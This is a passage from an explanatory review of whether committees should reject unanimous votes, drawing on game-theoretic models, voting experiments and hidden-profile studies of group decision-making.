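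Token dissent also makes the voting record misleading, because the last voter votes against their own view and an outsider cannot tell this from a real objection. Even so, surprisingly little information about the proposal is lost. If the first four members vote honestly and the fifth dissents whenever the others agree, a 4–1 vote implies a 94 per cent chance that the proposal is sound, compared with 93 per cent when every vote is honest. But outsiders no longer have any assurance that somebody looked for the proposal's faults.

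### When a ban deters outside control

If free members can always avoid unanimity, the remaining unanimous votes come from meetings in which nobody was able to dissent. This makes the case for automatic rejection much stronger. In the previous section's example, where members voted honestly, a ban was worthwhile only if a false approval was at least four times as bad as a false rejection. If free members cast token dissents when they need to, the ban affects only the 50 failed meetings, half of which concern sound proposals. It replaces 25 false approvals with 25 false rejections, so accuracy stays the same and the ban reduces harm whenever a false approval is the worse error. Dewan's Proposition 6 gives the same condition for a court.

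Dewan also argues that the ban discourages people from corrupting the bench. Suppose an outsider values a conviction at 100 and can control the whole bench for 60. Without a ban, the outsider gains 40. Under a ban, a unanimous vote to convict results in acquittal, so the outsider must also arrange a convincing dissent. If that costs another 50, the outsider loses 10 and has no reason to try. If it costs only 10, the outsider still gains 30 by ordering one judge to vote the other way. Proposition 5 therefore depends on a faked dissent being expensive.

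Dewan thinks the Sanhedrin's demand for recorded reasons made a dissent hard to fake, and adds that a corrupt dissenter had a whole night in which to confess. But if an honest bench agrees that the defendant is guilty, one of its members must also write a reasoned opinion they do not believe, or the bench must let the defendant go. The ban works as Dewan intends only if faking a dissent is hard for a controlled committee and easy for a free one. Only the controlled committee risks exposure, because a free judge has no conspiracy to reveal, but both have to do the work of inventing an argument.

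An outsider can also avoid having to fake dissent by leaving one member unbribed. If someone buys four votes on a board of five to get an unsound proposal approved, the fifth member still votes honestly, and votes no 70 per cent of the time. That no vote prevents unanimity, so the proposal passes 4–1.

Proposition 9 gives conditions under which this plot fails. If the free judge votes last and knows that such plots are reasonably common, 22 votes to convict look suspicious. A judge whose own evidence suggests innocence can then join the majority and trigger the acquittal. The outsider wins only when the judge's evidence is wrong, which happens at most 30 per cent of the time in this example. A free judge who votes early has no earlier votes to distrust and will unwittingly provide the dissent. But the outsider has to buy the senior judge to leave an early seat free, and Dewan assumes that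 the senior judge is more expensive.

Even if all judges cost the same, a large bench is much better protected against vote-buying than a small board. The early-seat scheme becomes unprofitable on a bench of 23 once each vote costs more than about 3 per cent of the outsider's prize, but on a board of five each vote must cost more than 17.5 per cent of it.

A ban on unanimity would not catch every form of control. After 2015, Poland's governing party packed the Constitutional Tribunal with loyal judges. The government needed only a majority to get the rulings it wanted, and the remaining independent judges kept publishing dissents. Dewan accepts that a ban would have done nothing there. A ban suits cases such as show trials, in which an outsider needs a particular verdict and one free vote might spoil it. But governments that hold show trials also remove the real defence and the recorded reasons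 that would make a fake dissent risky.

Under Proposition 7, a court that considers wrongful conviction the worse error should distrust only unanimous convictions, even if outsiders sometimes buy acquittals too. Reversing a unanimous acquittal would mean convicting someone whom no judge voted to convict. A committee that adopted a ban for Dewan's reasons would apply it only to the decision that outsiders are likely to want and that does more damage when wrong.

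### Members who want approval more than they should

There is also a case for unanimity bans that does not depend on corruption or conformity. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) consider members who vote independently but need less evidence to approve a proposal than the body they serve would. A board may be too willing to approve mergers, for instance. The body sees only the members' votes, not their evidence, and wants a voting rule that gets the best decisions from them.

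In the example, nine members each receive evidence that is right two times in three. The members would approve a proposal if at least three of them had favourable evidence, while the body would want at least five. If sound and unsound proposals are equally common, a proposal with favourable evidence from only three of the nine members has an 11 per cent chance of being sound. The accuracy figures below assume that the body wants a proposal approved if it has at least a 50 per cent chance of being sound, while the members would approve it at 6 per cent.

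Members would undermine the obvious solution, a requirement of five yes votes, by changing how they vote. A member with contrary evidence can change the outcome only when exactly four others vote yes. If those votes are honest, the chance that the proposal is sound is one in three. That is too low for the body to want the proposal approved, but more than high enough for the member to vote yes. When all the members adjust in the same way, those with contrary evidence vote yes about 59 per cent of the time. The committee then approves 93 per cent of unsound proposals, and its accuracy falls to 53 per cent.

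A body that wants honest votes could adopt the rule its members would choose themselves, which is to approve after three yes votes. The members then have no reason to mislead it, and accuracy is 68 per cent.

Kattwinkel and Winter improve on that rule. The body would like to stop approving proposals with only three yes votes, but a member with contrary evidence who expects three others to vote yes would then be tempted to add a fourth. To discourage this, the body also rejects proposals when all nine members vote yes. If a member has contrary evidence, the count can reach nine only if that member votes dishonestly, so the rejection penalizes dishonest yes votes. It also blocks few sound proposals, because only 2.6 per cent of them win the honest support of all nine members.

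In this example, the penalty is just strong enough to raise the minimum from three yes votes to four. Approving proposals with four to eight yes votes keeps members voting honestly and raises accuracy to 79 per cent. The best possible rule also rejects a few proposals at random when exactly four members vote yes, but this makes almost no difference. If the body could see the evidence directly, it would be right 86 per cent of the time.

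Their Theorem 5 shows that at least one of the best rules always has this shape, approving only when the number of yes votes falls within a band. Theorem 6 shows that when the body's threshold is high enough, any best rule that depends on the votes must be non-monotone.

The justification is quite different from Dewan's, because nothing is wrong with a unanimous vote in this model. Nine honest yes votes make the odds 512 to 1 that the proposal is sound, but the body rejects it anyway, purely to keep members honest in other meetings. The body must be able to promise this in advance and keep the promise even when a proposal is excellent.

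The model also doesn't support adding a ban to ordinary majority rule. If the same committee approved at five to eight votes, members with contrary evidence would still gain by voting yes, because the penalty at nine votes is too weak to deter them when the minimum is five. The designer has to know roughly how biased the members are and in which direction. If members were more reluctant to approve than the body, the argument would be reversed, and the body might have to approve a proposal that every member voted against.

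### Members with opposite biases

Chwe (2010), in *Anonymous Procedures for Condorcet's Model*, looked for a rule under which committee members with opposing biases would all vote honestly, and whose result would depend only on the number of votes, not on who cast them. If at least one member is strongly biased in each direction, every such rule either ignores the votes or is non-monotone, meaning that an extra vote for an option can make it less likely to win. A member counts as strongly biased if they consider one error more than twice as bad as the other, assuming that evidence is right two times in three and both answers are equally likely at the start.

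The best of these rules for an unbiased person is what Chwe calls the supermajority penalty, under which a modest majority wins but a very large one loses. An earlier version of Chwe's paper, *A Robust and Optimal Anonymous Procedure for Condorcet's Model* (2008), works out the rule for seven members who are each right two-thirds of the time.

| Yes votes out of 7 | Chance of approval |
|---|---|
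| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 68% |
| 2 or 3 | 0% |
| 4 or 5 | 100% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 7 | 0% |

The rule treats yes and no alike, so a proposal with no support passes. This makes the rule more radical than the Sanhedrin's, and it also makes the committee less accurate. When the proposal is sound, the chances of zero to seven yes votes are 1, 14, 84, 280, 560, 672, 448 and 128 out of 2,187. Multiplying each by the chance of approval and adding the results gives about 1,384, so the committee approves 63.3 per cent of sound proposals. By symmetry, it rejects the same share of unsound ones. An honest majority would be right 82.7 per cent of the time, and a single honest member 66.7 per cent.

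As Chwe would point out, a committee with strongly biased members cannot reach 82.7 per cent accuracy under majority rule, because those members would not vote honestly. But their dishonest votes can cancel out. If one of the seven members always votes yes and another always votes no, the other five decide by majority and are right 79.0 per cent of the time. This is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by changing their vote. Even if three members always vote yes and three always vote no, the seventh decides alone and is right 66.7 per cent of the time, which is still more often than under the supermajority penalty. Chwe's rule is the best only among rules that make everybody vote honestly.

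The supermajority penalty does better than majority rule when the biases are lopsided. If four of the seven members always vote the same way, majority rule is right only half of the time. The supermajority penalty is still right 63.3 per cent of the time if members tell the truth, but they have no incentive to, because lying neither helps nor hurts them. Chwe proves that the same holds for every rule of this type when there are strong biases on both sides.

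### If members can talk first

The rules in the last two sections work by keeping members uncertain about how the others will vote. Ali and Bohren (2019), in *Should straw polls be banned?*, explain that if members who want the same thing can talk in private beforehand, they share their evidence, agree on the decision they prefer and cast whatever votes produce it. Any voting rule under which the votes can change the result then leads to the same decision.

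A unanimity ban is such a rule. Talking before the vote removes both the harm that a ban does to an unbiased committee and the control it gives over a biased one. If Kattwinkel and Winter's nine members talk, they will discover whether at least three of them have favourable evidence. If so, they will cast eight yes votes and one no. The committee then approves everything its members like, as it did before the ban, and accuracy falls from 79 per cent to 68. The unbiased committee of five also gets its way by arranging a dissent, but its accuracy returns to 83.7 per cent.

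Ali and Bohren show that under an ordinary rule, with a fixed number of yes votes needed for approval, the body would gain nothing by forbidding private talk among members. This assumes that the body can choose the size of the committee and that members settle on the equilibrium they like best. Under a non-monotone rule, forbidding talk can help. A body that bans unanimous decisions to restrain biased members would therefore also have to stop them from talking privately, and would lose whatever they might have learned from each other.

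The result assumes that members have the same preferences. People with opposite biases may mislead each other in discussion just as they would in a vote, so the result may not apply to Chwe's committee. It also assumes that somebody is willing to cast the lone dissenting vote. If members refuse, or never thought to arrange this, a sound proposal can still fail because everyone votes for it.

### If the vote is only advice

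Many committees, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees, make recommendations and leave the decision to someone else. In *Voting to Persuade*, Wong, Yang and Zhao (2022) study a decision maker who sees each member's vote and then does whatever seems best, without having promised to follow any voting rule. The decision maker is more cautious about change than the committee.

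In the main model, each member's evidence can have any strength. If the votes can persuade the decision maker under any rule, they can do so when the decision maker requires unanimity, and a very cautious one may be persuaded by nothing else. Members vote yes more readily when more yes votes are required, so each yes vote is weaker evidence. But under the model's assumptions, the extra yes votes more than make up for this, so unanimity is not suspect and can convince a sceptical decision maker.

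The result changes when evidence is simply favourable or unfavourable. Suppose five members with a threshold of 50 per cent are each right 70 per cent of the time and all follow the same strategy. Acting on three yes votes can satisfy a decision maker with a threshold of up to 70 per cent. Waiting for four raises that limit to 80 per cent, but waiting for all five lowers it to 74 per cent, because members who know that a single no vote will block the proposal vote yes so freely that their agreement means less. Wong and colleagues show that with several grades of evidence, the pattern falls between the two models.

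Neither version supports rejecting unanimous advice, because in each of these equilibria five yes votes are more convincing than four, and a decision maker who is free to choose will act on them. This rules out Kattwinkel and Winter's penalty, which works only if members believe the body will reject a proposal it has good reason to accept. Dewan's reason for distrusting unanimity could still apply to advice, since a decision maker who suspects a shared failure can discount a unanimous recommendation without a formal rule. But once members expect that, they have the same reason to arrange a dissent as they would under a ban.

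## Comparing a ban with rules that require agreement

Nobody appears to have tested a unanimity ban, or any other non-monotone rule, in the laboratory. The research that Kattwinkel and Winter build on is theoretical, and Gunn and colleagues' figures for the Sanhedrin come from a model. The closest experiments compare majority rule with a unanimity requirement, the opposite of a ban. They show how people vote and talk when the rule gives them a reason to do something other than report their evidence, but they can't show whether a ban works.

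### Guessing the colour of a jar

Most of these experiments use the same task. A computer randomly picks one of two jars, one with mostly red balls and the other with mostly blue. Each member of a group privately sees one ball from that jar, and the group votes on which jar the computer picked. The experimenters know the right answer and what the group's combined evidence implied, so they can tell whether a wrong answer came from a bad decision or an unlucky draw.

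In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey used groups of three or six. Some decided by majority and others needed unanimity to choose one of the two answers, and some groups held a straw vote first. Without a straw vote, many people under unanimity voted for the answer that required it even when their own ball suggested the other answer, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted. This strategic voting helped, because honest votes would have blocked too many correct answers, but majority rule still did better. Holding a straw vote largely removed the difference between the two rules.

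*An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity rules, with and without free discussion. The rules produced different results when members could not talk, but much more similar results when they could. Members mostly told the truth in discussion, even when they wanted different outcomes and so had reasons to mislead each other.

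These results fit Ali and Bohren's argument that people who can talk and want the same thing will reach the same decision under any rule. But the experiments tested majority rule and unanimity requirements, under which a group that agrees only has to vote for what it wants. Under a ban, the group also has to pick a member to vote the other way. No experiment shows how often groups would think of this, or how often somebody would agree to do it.

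### When members answer for their own votes

In the standard task, everyone in the group earns the same amount. Real committee members may also care how they voted. An expert who votes to approve a drug, for example, may fear blame if it has severe side effects, even if the drug would have been approved without that vote.

Breitmoser and Valasek (2017), in *A rationale for unanimity in committees*, added this kind of concern to the task. They had 186 people in Berlin play 50 rounds in groups of three that changed each round. Each member's private evidence, red or blue, was right 60 per cent of the time. Members sent each other a one-word message about their evidence and then voted. In some sessions, each member earned 40 cents if the group was right and a bonus of 10 cents for personally voting red, whatever the group decided. In others, the amounts were 35 and 15 cents. The bonus made red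 the safe vote, like a vote against approving the drug.

Under majority rule, blue needed only two votes. A member could tell the others that the evidence was blue, let them vote for it, and collect the bonus by voting red. This did not work under the unanimity requirement, because blue needed all three votes. If the members did not agree after three attempts, the computer recorded a red vote for everyone, and they all received the bonus.

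| | Majority, small bonus | Unanimity requirement, small bonus | Majority, large bonus | Unanimity requirement, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest messages after red evidence | 90% | 96% | 79% | 94% |
| Honest messages after blue evidence | 84% | 86% | 87% | 86% |
| Best decision when red was best | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Best decision when blue was best | 61% | 83% | 60% | 83% |

Members lied in the way the incentives encouraged. Under majority rule, when the bonus was large and all three messages were blue, members who had lied about their evidence voted blue 16 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who had told the truth. Breitmoser and Valasek estimate that between 20 and 26 per cent of people followed the lie-and-collect strategy under majority rule, and found no sign of it under the unanimity requirement.

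The improvement of 22 or 23 percentage points in the last row applies to few rounds. "Best" means best for the members, including their bonuses, so blue was the best decision only when all three had blue evidence, which should happen in 14 per cent of rounds. Averaged over all rounds, the unanimity requirement improved decisions by only about two percentage points.

A ban on unanimous votes for blue would push the incentives the other way. Blue could then win only with exactly two votes, so whenever it won, the one dissenter would collect the bonus. Every member would want to be that dissenter, but if two members dissented, blue would lose. The equivalent in a real committee is a member who votes no to avoid blame while hoping that the proposal passes. Majority rule already allows this, but a ban gives that member a respectable excuse, because the proposal may need a no vote to pass.

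People were also less calculating than the theory assumes. With the large bonus and majority rule, the standard prediction is that messages carry no information and the group always chooses red. But groups chose blue 60 per cent of the time when all three members had blue evidence. *Why Do Committees Work?* (Breitmoser and Valasek, 2023) analysed the same experiment and found that members were more honest than was profitable and greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would decide the result. Overreaction, meaning that people read too much into each piece of evidence, best explained their behaviour. A model with perfect reasoning and random slips explained about 40 per cent of behaviour, and allowing for overreaction raised this to 87 per cent.

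This matters for a ban because the previous section's predictions depended on members working out what to do when all the others vote yes. People who focus on their own evidence may vote honestly instead. Honest voting would hurt a committee of five that votes secretly without talking, because that committee does better under a ban if one member always dissents.

### When talking has a price

Busy members may decide that a discussion is not worth the time. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, tested how this choice depends on the voting rule. Their 485 participants in Rome worked in groups of five and saw balls that pointed to the right answer 70 per cent of the time, much like the committee of five in the earlier sections. Each member earned one euro for a correct group decision and nothing for a wrong one. Before voting, the group could open an online chat, which was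 either free or cost each member 20 or 60 cents a minute.

The experiment compared majority rule with two kinds of unanimity requirement. Under the one-sided requirement, red needed all five votes to win, and blue won otherwise. Under the consensus rule, either answer needed all five votes. If the group did not agree, it made no decision and each member earned one cent.

When talking was free, nearly every group talked. Majority and consensus groups then chose the answer their combined evidence favoured about equally often (95.6 and 94.4 per cent of the time), compared with 86.3 per cent for groups under the one-sided requirement. Results differed more between the rules when talking cost money.

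| | Majority | One-sided requirement | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that talked, low cost | 48.5% | 33.3% | 99.0% |
| Groups that talked, high cost | 52.8% | 7.1% | 100% |
| Decision matched the evidence, low cost | 75.8% | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Decision matched the evidence, high cost | 87.0% | 70.7% | 81.5% |
| No decision, low cost | None | None | 8.1% |
| No decision, high cost | None | None | 15.7% |

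The experimenters changed who could open the chat along with the voting rule, so the results don't establish that requiring consensus makes people want to talk. Opening the chat took one member under consensus, three under majority rule and all five under the one-sided requirement. If each member independently wanted to talk half of the time under every voting rule, the chat would open 97 per cent of the time under consensus, 50 per cent under majority rule and 3 per cent under the one-sided requirement. Those figures are close to the results at high cost, and at low cost only the 33.3 per cent is far off. Most of the difference in the table could therefore come from the rule about opening the chat. A committee that wants more discussion could let any one member call for it without changing the voting rule.

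The benefit for decisions is also uncertain. Puca and colleagues found no significant difference between consensus and majority rule when talking was costly, if a failure to decide counts as a bad result. Consensus looks better if the failures are left out, at 90.1 per cent when the cost was low and 96.7 per cent when it was high. But this comparison overstates the benefit of consensus if groups tend to get stuck on hard cases, because majority groups have to decide those too.

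In later rounds, one member of each group saw three balls instead of one, and nobody else knew who it was. Majority groups now opened the chat about 80 per cent of the time even when it cost money, probably because there was more to learn. Consensus groups made fewer wrong decisions than majority groups when talking was free (7.8 compared with 17.8 per cent) and when it was cheap (9.9 compared with 19.0 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance). At high cost, the rates were almost equal (15.2 and 15.9 per cent). Consensus groups made fewer wrong decisions partly because they sometimes made no decision, which may be acceptable for a jury that can be replaced but not for a committee facing an emergency.

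Puca and colleagues found that almost all the groups that opened the chat shared their evidence. In rounds without a better-informed member, the share of talking majority groups that also discussed how to vote fell from 98 per cent when chat was free to 30 per cent at the high price. The consensus groups that talked all continued to discuss how to vote, because a single stray vote would ruin the result. Nearly 16 per cent of consensus groups still failed to reach a decision at the high price, although almost all of them had shared their evidence.

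If groups with the same goal sometimes fail to cast five matching votes, some groups under a ban would presumably also fail to arrange four matching votes and one dissent, especially in a hurry.

### Objecting without blocking

Under a unanimity requirement, members with mild doubts have to either block the proposal or hide their doubts. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, tested a rule that avoids this. Members could vote for a proposal, vote against it or veto it. It passed if nobody vetoed it and more members voted for it than against it. The experiment used the same kind of task, with red and blue evidence equally reliable, and members could not talk to each other.

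Groups with this rule made about a third as many mistakes as groups that required unanimity, mainly because they rejected far fewer good proposals. The theory also predicts an improvement for our committee of five. If its members vote honestly and never use the veto, the result is the same as under majority rule, and they are right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent when they vote strategically under a unanimity requirement.

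Bouton and colleagues found no significant difference between the rules when a single piece of evidence against a proposal was enough to justify rejecting it. Blocking the proposal was then the right response, so the extra option did not help.

Majority rule with a veto works well because members can express a doubt without deciding the outcome. A ban makes this harder, because a no vote may be either a real objection or a token dissent. A committee could separate the two by adding a third option to the ballot, such as "approve, and here is the case against". If these votes counted as dissent, nobody would have to misstate their opinion to save a proposal. But members could then avoid the ban by having one of them write out objections, so in practice the rule would require little more than recording reasons.

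### Where the pressure to persuade stops

Under a unanimity requirement, four members of a five-person committee who support a proposal cannot pass it until the fifth agrees, so they have to persuade that member or wear them down. Under majority rule, the four can ignore the fifth member. If the committee also bans unanimous decisions, the four have a reason not to persuade the fifth, because a fifth yes vote would defeat the proposal.

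A ban would ease the pressure to give in that lone dissenters often face, because their colleagues would welcome a no vote. But those colleagues would have little reason to ask about the objection behind it. Suppose the dissenter is the only member who has read the report showing that the proposal is dangerous. A unanimity requirement gives the others a strong reason to find out why that person objects. Under a ban, they can approve the proposal 4–1 without finding out.

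A lone dissenter can block a decision under a unanimity requirement, whereas under a ban that dissent allows the decision to pass. A ban therefore creates no pressure to hear out a lone dissenter, and experiments that find better discussion under a unanimity requirement should not count as evidence for a ban. A ban does put pressure on a group with no dissenter, but a token dissent relieves it. When the members are more evenly divided, a ban changes little, and members face the same incentives as under majority rule.

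Evidence about who speaks has the same problem. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, had groups of men and women discuss how income should be distributed and then decide by majority or unanimously. Women generally spoke less than men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women when the decision had to be unanimous, and in groups with many women under majority rule. The first result is probably because a small minority matters more when its consent is necessary. A ban does not make anyone's consent necessary, so we should not expect it to have the same effect.

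### Designing the missing experiment

A direct test could give the jar task to groups of five, with one answer standing for approving a proposal and the other for rejecting it. Some groups would use ordinary majority rule, some would use majority rule but automatically reject unanimous approvals, and some would have to reconsider a unanimous approval after a delay. Adding groups with a unanimity requirement would allow comparison with the earlier experiments. Half of the groups under each rule should be able to talk before voting, because the effect of a ban probably depends heavily on discussion.

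The experiment would also need failures that affect all five votes at once, because without them a ban could only do harm. In a known share of rounds, the computer could replace all five votes with yes votes, as in Dewan's model of a controlled court. In another version, all five members would unknowingly see the same ball, so their agreement would reflect only one piece of evidence. This version is a harder test for the ban because the shared ball still indicates the right answer more often than not.

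Members should privately state their answer before each vote. Comparing these answers with the votes would show how many dissents were token. Drawing coloured balls is a poor substitute for reading a report and forming an opinion. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* describes an experiment in which voters receive no such ready-made evidence and form their beliefs through their own reasoning. A later version of the test could do the same, provided the question still had a known answer.

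The number of groups needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose majority rule is right 83.7 per cent of the time and the ban reduces this to 73.7 per cent. If each group makes one decision, the experiment would need about 260 groups (1,300 people) for each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If accuracy were close to 50 per cent, it would need about 390 groups for each rule to detect a difference of the same size.

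A study would need fewer people if each group made several decisions. With 20 decisions each, about 26 groups per rule would be enough if the correlation among a group's results were 0.05, and about 63 if it were 0.2. This works best if the groups stay together. Breitmoser and Valasek formed new groups after each round, as did Puca and colleagues, so everyone in a session could influence everyone else. That makes the session the safest unit to count, and there were only 16 sessions in Berlin and 24 in Rome.

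The difference in accuracy may be smaller than ten percentage points. With a 5 per cent failure rate and honest votes, accuracy fell from 82.0 to 74.1 per cent in the earlier calculations, and detecting that fall would take about 430 single-decision groups for each rule. An experiment would also have to measure false approvals separately, because the ban is meant to reduce them. In the same example, the ban reduces false approvals from 20.5 to 15.3 per cent of unsound proposals, and detecting this would take about 840 unsound proposals for each rule. Making failures happen in 20 per cent of rounds would reduce that number to about 65. But members who knew failures were this common might vote differently, so the result might not apply to a committee where failures are rare.

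The most urgent question is whether groups that talk will arrange a dissent when they need one, and a smaller experiment could answer it. The ban does not reduce the accuracy of our committee of five if groups always do this, but accuracy falls from 83.7 to 50 per cent if they never do and always vote together after talking. About 30 groups for each rule could distinguish these two extremes. If half of the groups arranged a dissent, detecting the loss would take about 100 groups for each rule.

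## Bringing out the disagreement members already hold

A ban on unanimity can make a committee produce a vote against a proposal even if no member has a reason to oppose it. Often, though, one member knows of a fault that the others have never heard about. Experiments with hidden profiles show that such facts rarely change a group's decision, and they suggest what a committee could do about this before voting.

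### How three careful people can agree on the wrong choice

Suppose a nurse, an engineer and a pharmacist must decide whether their hospital should buy a new infusion pump. Ten facts matter equally. All three members know the four in the pump's favour, which are its low price, light weight, easy cleaning and long battery life. Each member also knows a different two of its six faults. The nurse knows that the alarm is too quiet and the tubing comes loose. The engineer knows that the casing cracks and spare parts take months to arrive. The pharmacist knows that the drug list is out of date and the display rounds off small doses.

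| | Facts for the pump | Facts against the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4 | 2 |
| Engineer | The same 4 | 2 others |
| Pharmacist | The same 4 | 2 others |
| Committee as a whole | 4 | 6 |

All three vote for the pump, although together they have more evidence against it than for it. Nobody has given in to pressure or reasoned badly.

A court can make the same mistake. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people know the same two facts that suggest a suspect is guilty, and each knows a different fact that suggests innocence. Each leans towards guilt, but their combined evidence favours innocence by three facts to two. If all 23 judges of a Sanhedrin were in this position, Rav Kahana's rule would rightly free the defendant. But it would also free a defendant whose guilt was obvious, and the judges would not learn which kind of case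 they had heard.

Discussion often doesn't solve the problem, because a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. Stasser and Titus (1985) explained this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. If each member of the hospital committee mentions any fact they know 40 per cent of the time, a fact known to all three comes up 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), but a fact known to one comes up only 40 per cent of the time. On average, the committee will hear 3.1 of the four shared advantages and 2.4 of the six unshared faults, so the discussion will favour the pump.

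People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer. If members mention each advantage 50 per cent of the time and each fault 30 per cent of the time, they will mention an average of 3.5 advantages and 1.8 faults.

Adding members who know only the common facts would not help bring out a fact that only one member knows. In a committee of six, a fact known to everyone would come up 95 per cent of the time, while a fact known to one member would still come up 40 per cent of the time. This is consistent with earlier studies described in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, in which larger groups talked for longer and spent more of the discussion on common facts.

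### When researchers scatter the facts

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and the others had four each. All three had four bad points. When every member read everything, 15 of 18 groups (83 per cent) chose the best candidate.

In the other groups, each member read all of the best candidate's bad points but only two of the eight good ones. Together, the members still had every fact, and the researchers had warned them that their information might differ. Only 7 of these 38 groups (18 per cent) chose the best candidate. Discussion did not correct the members' first impressions, and slightly fewer members privately preferred the best candidate afterwards than before.

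Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help groups choose the best candidate. They gave some four-member groups facts that pointed every member towards the same inferior candidate, and gave other groups facts meant to split the members between two inferior candidates. The first groups chose the best candidate 24 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent. Only seven groups succeeded in total, so the difference could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that conflict helped. All seven included at least two members who had preferred the best candidate from the start.

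This was a weak test of disagreement, because people who read conflicting facts did not always form conflicting preferences. Later researchers calculated that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of preferences that Stasser and Titus intended.

### Separating disagreement from being right

In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship. Groups that began by agreeing on a wrong candidate never chose the right one. Groups with a single dissenter chose the right one 5 per cent of the time, and groups in which each member preferred a different candidate did so 50 per cent of the time.

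The last figure is weaker evidence for disagreement than it looks. If three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must prefer the right one, and that person may have persuaded the others. The researchers also varied the facts, not the preferences, so groups whose members preferred different candidates may have differed from the other groups in other ways too.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, solved the first problem by adding a fourth candidate, so that all three members of a group could prefer different wrong candidates. They dealt with much of the second problem by asking students for their preferences and using the answers to form the groups.

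The students were choosing an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each rival had four good and six bad. Each member saw only three of the best candidate's good points and all three bad ones, but saw all four of each rival's good points and only two of the bad ones. In preliminary tests, 87 per cent of students who saw all the facts chose the best candidate, compared with 11 per cent of those who saw one member's share.

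In the main experiment, students studied their facts for 25 minutes, privately wrote down their choice and handed in all their sheets. The experimenters told each group of three that some of their information differed and that one candidate was clearly the best. Discussion had no time limit, and the final choice had to be unanimous. The results cover 135 groups.

| Before discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
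|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 100% |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two preferred one wrong candidate, one preferred another | 28% |
| Each preferred a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two preferred the same wrong candidate, one preferred the best | 65% |
| Two preferred different wrong candidates, one preferred the best | 59% |

When no member preferred the best candidate at the start, disagreement raised the success rate from 7 to 26 per cent (combining two-way and three-way splits). Having a member who already preferred the best candidate raised it to 62 per cent. Whether the group split two ways or three made almost no difference.

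The benefit of disagreement alone is the less certain finding. Of the 28 like-minded groups, 2 chose the best candidate, compared with 12 of the 46 groups that disagreed but had no supporter of that candidate. If one more like-minded group had succeeded, the difference would not have been statistically significant. Nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without a supporter still got the answer wrong. The statistical evidence for the effect of having a supporter is much stronger, although students who saw the best candidate's merits from partial facts may also have been better judges than the rest.

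Groups that disagreed brought up 71 per cent of the facts and talked for about 26 minutes, while like-minded groups brought up 54 per cent and talked for about 15 minutes. Members of one like-minded group discussed no facts. They compared preferences, found that they matched and made their choice. Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to keep repeating common facts and facts that suited their own preferences. On an index of this bias, where 0.5 means none, they scored 0.55 and the like-minded groups scored 0.63.

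Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether one difference can account for another, to find out why disagreement helped. Groups that disagreed talked more about the best candidate, and this accounted for their better decisions. They talked more about that candidate mainly because they discussed everything more intensively. Lower bias explained a smaller part, and explained nothing further once the analysis controlled for intensity.

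The researchers still think lower bias matters, because groups in other studies had talked more without deciding better. In their own study too, groups that split three ways brought up more facts than groups with one dissenter (74 against 67 per cent) but were no more accurate. The researchers did not control how much each group talked, so the analysis can't prove that fuller discussion caused the better decisions.

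For a committee considering a ban, the timing of agreement matters most. Every group in this experiment had to end with a unanimous choice, so a ban on unanimous final votes would have blocked right and wrong choices alike. Members' private choices before discussion were more informative: when facts were scattered among members, 7 per cent of the groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate ended up choosing the right one, compared with 43 per cent of the groups that began divided.

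But early agreement is not always a bad sign. If 87 per cent of fully informed students prefer the best candidate, about two-thirds of groups of three will agree on that candidate before they talk. All 19 fully informed groups chose correctly. Early agreement is suspicious when members have seen different facts. Even then, a real committee will be wrong less often than the partly informed groups in the experiment, because the researchers chose facts that would mislead them.

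### Board members do no better than students

In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar task to 141 managing and supervisory board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. In a preliminary test, all eight board members who saw every fact picked the best of three candidates. When the facts were spread among the members of each three-person group, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19 per cent) picked the best candidate. Of the 35 groups that began with a majority for one candidate, 29 chose that candidate. Members were generally confident in their decisions, but their confidence did not predict whether they were right.

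In seven groups, each of the three members first preferred a different candidate, so one of them must have preferred the best candidate. None of these groups chose that candidate. If such groups succeeded 59 per cent of the time, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found, all seven would fail about once in 500 tries.

Differences in procedure may explain the gap. The board members had 15 minutes to reach a decision, while the students had no time limit. The instructor also did not explicitly tell the board members that their colleagues had different facts. Disagreement may help only when people know they have something to learn from each other and have time to learn it.

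Groups have a well-established difficulty using facts that are scattered among their members. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony*, Lu and colleagues' 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was scattered in this way (a "hidden profile") than when everyone had all of it.

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Teams that discussed more facts known to only one member tended to perform better, with a correlation of 0.50 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlation for general openness was 0.32. Teams whose members were less alike tended to share less, although they probably had more to gain. These correlations don't show that making a team share more would improve its results by the same amount.

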